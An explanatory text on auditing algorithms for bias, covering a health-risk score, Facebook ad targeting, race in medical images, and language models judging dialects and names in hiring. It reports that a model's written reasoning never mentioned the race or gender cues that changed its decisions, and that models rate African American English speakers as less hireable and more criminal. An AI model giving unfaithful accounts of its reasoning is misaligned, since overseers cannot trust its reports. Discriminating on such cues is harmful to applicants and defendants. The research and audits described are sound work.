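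### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Hospitals and insurers in the US use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one such algorithm that affects millions of patients. It calculated a risk score from insurance claims and did not use race.

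The auditors had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large health system, according to a summary by NIHCM, a US health care research foundation. They compared the scores with those patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

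The disparity came from the prediction target. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and the programs used that to measure how much care the patient needed. But Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients, partly because they had less access to care. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* lists some of the reasons the researchers suggested, including lower incomes and difficulty getting to appointments.

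Suppose each chronic condition costs $2,000 a year in one group and $1,600 in another with poorer access to care, and a program admits everyone with a predicted annual cost of at least $10,000. Even if the model predicts every patient's cost perfectly, a patient in the first group qualifies with five conditions, while one in the second needs seven.

Both a contribution audit and an ordinary fairness metric could miss the problem. An auditor could add race to the inputs and retrain, as in step 5 of the audit. But if past spending is already an input, it is low for the same reasons as future spending, so race may add nothing to the prediction and its plot would be flat. Metrics that compare predictions with the recorded target can also show no problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the cost predictions were equally accurate for Black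 and white patients. The auditors found the disparity only because they compared the scores with a second measure, illness.

The manufacturer confirmed the result on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined costs with health. This reduced the bias by 86% by one measure, according to Chicago Booth Review, or by 84% according to Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*. No input column had to be removed, because most of the reduction came from changing the target.

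The original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical center, a limit that *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* stresses. However, the manufacturer's larger test makes it unlikely that the result was specific to that center. The study may also have understated the disparity, because it measured illness by the chronic conditions in patients' records. A condition appears there only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their records suggest.

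### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser, called the source audience, and found other users who resembled them. After housing groups sued, Facebook agreed in March 2019 to offer a modified version, called Special Ad Audiences, for housing, credit and job ads. Facebook kept running the original tool, but the modified version did not consider age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code, or whom a user was interested in.

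This let Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) run something close to an experiment in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*. They had no access to the code and acted as ordinary advertisers. They used public voter records to build source audiences of 10,000 people with a known mix of men and women, gave each list to both tools, and paid to show the same ad to the two resulting audiences. Facebook reported the gender and age of the people who saw the ad.

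When the source audience was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the original tool and 91.2% through the modified one. When it was all men, men made up over 99% with the original tool and over 95% with the modified one. Removing the fields therefore narrowed the difference in results between the two source audiences by about a tenth at most. The results for age were similarly close. With a source audience of 18- to 24-year-olds, the average age of the people who saw the ad was 21.9 with either tool.

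This effect is much smaller than in Höltgen and Oliver's census data, where removing sex eliminated up to four fifths of the gap, partly because of the audit's design. When a source audience contains only women, looking for similar people is almost the same task as looking for women, so any sign of gender in a user's online behavior is useful. Most employers' lists would be less skewed by gender. Each tool also selected only 1% of US users, so it could choose the people whose behavior gave the clearest signals.

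The researchers therefore also tried a realistic list. They guessed millions of email addresses ending in @fb.com, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to its own employees' accounts. The researchers then requested a Special Ad audience of similar people. Men made up 88% of the people reached by a job ad shown to this audience, compared with 54% for an audience based on random phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15% for the random audience. An employer using the tool to find people like its current staff would have reproduced the staff's imbalance without entering anyone's gender.

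Facebook did not report race, so the researchers had to measure it indirectly. They uploaded lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters from North Carolina and used Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. If an ad could reach 81,000 people on the white list, and excluding that list lowered an audience's estimated reach by 37,000, then about 46% of those 81,000 people were in the audience.

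| Source audience and tool | Share of the Black list in the audience | Share of the white list in the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Black voters, original tool | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters, modified tool | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters, original tool | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters, modified tool | 10.4% | 35.8% |

In this test the modified tool was no less skewed than the original. The ratio between the two lists rose from 3.8 to 5.1 for the Black source audience and from 2.5 to 3.4 for the white one. In a repetition with 20 separate samples of each group, the modified tool's skew was slightly smaller, so the increase was probably due to chance. Race was not among the removed fields, so this part of the study shows the effect of removing possible proxies, such as zip code and school.

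The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on gender because most members of each audience were not on the voter lists, and Sapiezynski and colleagues call the race results suggestive rather than conclusive. The gender figures are limited in a different way. They describe who saw the ad, which depends on both the audience and a second Facebook system that decides which audience members see which ad. When the researchers showed different job ads to one roughly balanced Special Ad audience, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those who saw an ad for AI jobs were men. The second system affects both tools, so it can't easily explain why their results were so similar, but because of it, even a perfectly balanced audience would not guarantee balanced delivery.

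Facebook removed the fields it had promised to remove, and an audit of the list of inputs would have confirmed this. Sapiezynski and colleagues do not accuse the company of breaking the settlement.

### Which evidence revealed each harm

The table compares what the auditors had with what a plot of the protected attribute's contribution could have shown.

| System | Evidence the auditors had | What a contribution plot for the attribute could show | Further evidence needed |
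|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores, some inputs, recorded outcomes | Whether race is an input, if the company released the formula | The missing questionnaire answers |
| Rotterdam | The model and its training records, without outcomes | The direct effects of gender and age, and part of the effect of language | Outcomes, to compare error rates |
| Amsterdam | The model, and error counts by group | Nothing, since the attributes were not inputs | Error rates by group, including in live use |
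| Health-risk score | Scores, costs and medical records | Nothing, since race was not an input | A measure of need other than cost |
| Special Ad Audiences | Chosen source audiences and the resulting delivery | Nothing, since gender and age were not inputs | The groups of the people reached |

The Rotterdam audit is the clearest success for contribution audits. Changing the gender input revealed a direct penalty for women that an auditor comparing only average scores could easily have dismissed. Austria's job-seeker model was even easier to audit, because its published formula subtracts points for being a woman.

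In Amsterdam, comparing error rates by group revealed the disparity by nationality. The city could then have looked for its source by calculating how much each feature contributed to the gap in average scores between groups. None of the 15 shape plots could have revealed the disparity, because they show how the score changes with the number of addresses, for example, but not how many addresses people in each group have.

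Even that combination could have failed for the health-risk score. The gap in average scores would have led an auditor to past spending, which the firm could have defended as an excellent predictor of the target. The auditors had to ask whether cost was the right target, which requires knowing what the program is for. The same question applies to COMPAS, which predicts new arrests, while the courts care about new crimes. But no one has an independent record of crimes to check the scores against, as the medical records made possible for the health-risk score.

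Both Dutch cities released their models, Rotterdam under some pressure, while auditors of the three companies' systems relied on public records, a hospital system's data and paid advertisements. Access to the model was not always the most useful kind of access. Rotterdam's reporters had the model but could not say whether the city's suspicions about women were more often wrong, and Obermeyer and colleagues established their main result by comparing scores with medical records, without examining how the algorithm worked. An auditor who has to choose should probably ask first for outcomes by group if the protected attribute is not among the inputs, and for the ability to run the model if it is.

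Amsterdam's arrangement, in which city staff ran the outsiders' tests, is one way to get both. Lighthouse Reports suggests that it could become a template for auditing public systems. The arrangement would work better if an independent body ran the tests, because a city could alter the totals to hide a disparity before sending them.

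## Text and images, where there is no column to remove

An employer that screens résumés with a language model has no column for sex to delete. A résumé can reveal the applicant's sex through a first name, a women's college or a softball team, and deleting the name leaves the other clues. With a chest X-ray, nobody can say which part of the image would need to be removed to hide a protected attribute.

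### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Obvious proxies did not explain these results, since body mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65.

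The researchers also could not locate the information within the image. In most cases, one ninth of an X-ray was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Covering the regions that had most influenced the network lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67. Even predictions from images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels were better than chance. A hospital therefore can't remove race by cropping or blurring its scans and still keep them useful for diagnosis.

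As with proxies in tables, being able to recover race does not show that a diagnostic model uses it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work on networks trained to diagnose a single disease. Their internal representations differed slightly by race, but about as much as those of a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose had apparently added little or no reliance on race. A more direct test is to erase the demographic information and see whether the errors change. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) sets up such a test for X-ray models, comparing before and after the erasure how often they call sick patients in each group healthy.

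### Judgments that change with dialect

For text, the evidence that models act on such signals is stronger. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) collected tweets in African American English and standard American English, many of them in pairs with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They asked 12 language models, including GPT-4, to judge the person who wrote each tweet. The prompts did not mention race.

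In one hypothetical trial, a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence. The models returned a conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they returned a death sentence rather than life in prison in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

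Developers use training with human feedback to make models helpful and inoffensive. This training made GPT-3.5's descriptions of African Americans much more positive when the researchers asked about them directly, but had no clear effect on its judgments of the dialect.

The effect persists in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 of these models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short personal introductions written in both varieties. All 19 rated the African American English versions as less hireable, by 30.5 percentage points on average. That figure comes from only 15 pairs of texts, with dialect features added systematically. The drop would probably be smaller for a résumé with one or two such features, since Hofmann and colleagues found weaker associations in texts with fewer dialect features.

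In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. When the models rated each tweet separately, the differences between dialects were mostly small to moderate. The differences grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. Some other Llama models did not show the same increase. Still, employers often use models to rank applicants against each other, so a test that scores one applicant at a time may understate the bias.

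A model can react to the prestige of a dialect as well as to the race it suggests. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured which adjectives ten models associated with possible tenants, neighbors and roommates. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Standard Nigerian English did better than American English for tenants but worse as the relationship became more personal. The study measured word probabilities, not housing decisions. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, although two native speakers checked them.

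### Equal outcomes through awareness

A developer who can't delete the attribute can instead train the model until its outcomes are equal across groups. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, studied what this does inside an image classifier. They trained networks on celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male" to predict one label while treating another as the protected attribute. A penalty in the training objective grew with the difference in average score between the two groups, which pushed the networks toward demographic parity.

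For each of 72 pairs of labels, they trained networks with 12 penalty strengths. They then tested how well a linear model could predict the protected attribute from the network's last layer, the list of numbers from which it calculates its decision. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to predict, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. In networks trained to predict the label "attractive", the linear model's accuracy at predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

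The result makes sense because the network can equalize the rates only by distinguishing between the groups, as the salary model did when it closed its gap with a bonus for past part-time work.

Being able to read gender from the last layer doesn't prove that the decision depends on it, so Lohaus and colleagues went further. They trained a network with two outputs, $f(x)$ for the task and $g(x)$ for the protected attribute, and added them:

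$$F(x) = f(x) + a_1\,g(x) + a_2$$

Both outputs are weighted sums of the same last layer, so a developer can merge them into one. The merged network looks like an ordinary classifier with no separate part for gender. With suitable values of $a_1$ and $a_2$, its decisions matched those of a network trained with the penalty about as closely as that network's own decisions matched when it was retrained from a new random start. The researchers then replaced each person's $g(x)$ with the typical value for the other gender. For the networks closest to parity, this changed up to 30% of the decisions on "attractive", compared with about 7% from retraining alone.

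The 30% figure comes from the two-output copy, so it is indirect evidence about the original. For "smiling", where the penalty reduced a small gap only slightly, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect the same result from methods that try to remove the attribute from the representation, which usually reduce accuracy more.

Their experiments are nonetheless a strong argument against equating fairness with ignoring the attribute. The acceptance rates became more equal because the networks used gender, so equal rates are not evidence that a model ignores it. Lohaus and colleagues argue that such training has the same effect as setting a different cutoff for each group, so it amounts to disparate treatment and is likely to be unlawful in many US settings. They want the law changed to allow it.

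### Matched inputs

In tabular data, an auditor can change the entry for race and see whether the prediction changes. The nearest equivalent for text is to give the model two versions of a résumé that differ only in a name or pronoun. The auditor then uses the difference in decisions in place of the contribution score.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and the model decided whether to offer each a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The resulting gap in interview rates was 2.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with large US employers. None of the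 13 later models significantly favored white names, and nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favored women.

The apparent reversal depends on a single model from 2023, and the newest model in the study dates from April 2026. An average gap can also hide many changed decisions. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 3.0 points, but the two applicants got different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences canceled out, as contributions with opposite signs do, and some may reflect particular names rather than race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) deals with the effect of particular names by using 40 names for each of eight combinations of race and gender.

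The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) started with short prompts that told the model not to discriminate, and changing the name on a real résumé made almost no difference. The paper then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points in favor of Black applicants. With the same kind of text from Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text changed little.

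Results from other tests differ even in the direction of the effect. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit by Wilson and Caliskan in which systems that retrieve résumés by similarity to a job description favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons between names remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking for a ranking instead of a rating had effects about as large as those of the names.

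An audit's result also depends on which cue it changes. In Törnberg's study, the same models that penalized African American English by 30.5 points rated hireability 3.1 points higher for Black names in a separate set of texts. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to test for. An audit that changed only names would miss the larger effect and might report a bias in the opposite direction.

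### Attribution to words

An auditor can also treat each word as a feature and estimate its contribution, for example with Shapley values. The calculation requires leaving words out, which often produces unnatural sentences. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this by testing whole features of the dialect, such as "finna" for the near future, "ain't" as a negation, or a missing "is" or "are". Each of the eight features evoked the stereotypes by itself, some much more strongly than others. No single word was responsible, so deleting one word would leave most of the signal.

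Asking a model for its reasons is not a reliable way to find out whether a protected attribute affected its decision. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned either one.

### Removing a direction from the representation

With access to a model's internals, a developer can try to remove the attribute there. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or vector. Let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the average vectors for texts about two groups, such as men and women. The difference between them gives a direction for gender, which the developer scales to length 1:

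$$u = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\lVert r_+ - r_- \rVert}$$

A linear projection then removes from any vector $v$ the part that lies along this direction:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u)\,u$$

Afterwards $v' \cdot u = 0$ for every text. But zero may be a value the model never encountered in training, and in preliminary tests this edit left Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks therefore moved every vector to the midpoint between the groups:

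$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u)$$

If the averages along $u$ are 3 for men and 1 for women, every text gets a value of 2. This resembles train-then-mask, which also gives everyone the same value of the attribute. They calculated separate directions for race and gender, after adjusting for how much each number in the vector normally varies, and applied the edit in every layer.

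In the four open models Karvonen and Marks tested, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when they replaced the names with membership in a college's alumni group. Before the edit, models had favored applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Because the race direction came from a separate set of invented texts, the edit's success suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. Karvonen and Marks did not test dialect, which might involve other directions.

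A linear projection can leave part of the attribute behind. Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities*, tried a related projection on chest X-rays. With one row per patient, $X$ contains the protected attributes and $Z$ the numbers that a network calculated from the scans:

$$Z^{c} = \big(I - X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\big)\,Z$$

The formula uses linear regression to predict each column of $Z$ from the attributes, then subtracts the prediction. The predictions of a diagnostic model trained on $Z^c$ were still related to race and age, because the model uses a nonlinear function to turn its weighted sum into a probability. For fluid around the lungs, the coefficient for Black patients shrank from −0.483 to −0.117, and the one for age from 2.237 to 0.453. A version of the formula that accounts for the nonlinear function brought both close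 to zero. This doesn't necessarily help patients, because if the condition really is more common at older ages, a prediction unrelated to age has lost useful information.

In *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Sun, Li and Sun (2026) instead trained the network itself to keep demographic information out of its representation of disease. By their own measure, this removed 59% of the demographic structure and slightly lowered average AUC.

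### Can a general-purpose model be unaware?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that fairness through unawareness is impossible for general-purpose language models. These models learn from huge collections of text that state or hint at people's sex, origin and religion throughout, and removing those details would damage the text. In their example, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Replacing "Portugal" with "a country" would keep readers from seeing why the trip was easy or inferring that she probably went to Brazil. Outsiders also couldn't check that a developer had removed everything, because developers disclose little about their training data.

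Removing the attribute from the finished model creates a different problem, because the same model is used for many tasks. A lender may want it to ignore gender, but a doctor may need it to account for pregnancy. Anthis and colleagues also cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found that removing a gender direction from word representations was "mostly hiding the bias", since words with similar gender associations stayed close together.

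The argument seems right about the model as a whole, but an employer uses the model for one task, with a fixed prompt and a known kind of applicant. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines unawareness by the input at the time of use, requiring the same output with and without the explicit mention of a social group. An auditor can test that for a single hiring prompt and extend the test to names, colleges and dialect. Passing would show that the decisions don't respond to those cues, though the model could still respond to others.

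Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluations tied to a specific context and doubt that simple trick tests can establish much. Karvonen and Marks' results support both points, since adding a paragraph about the company was enough to bring back a gap. The auditor therefore needs the employer's actual prompt and has to repeat the test when the employer changes the prompt or the model. If one model summarizes résumés and another scores the summaries, the auditor has to test them together, because two components that each pass alone can still form an unfair system.

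Tests with matched inputs also can't measure the gap between groups of real applicants, whose résumés differ in more than their names. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers. Swapping names could show whether such software responds to them, but measuring its effect on those groups requires records of who applied and who was rejected.
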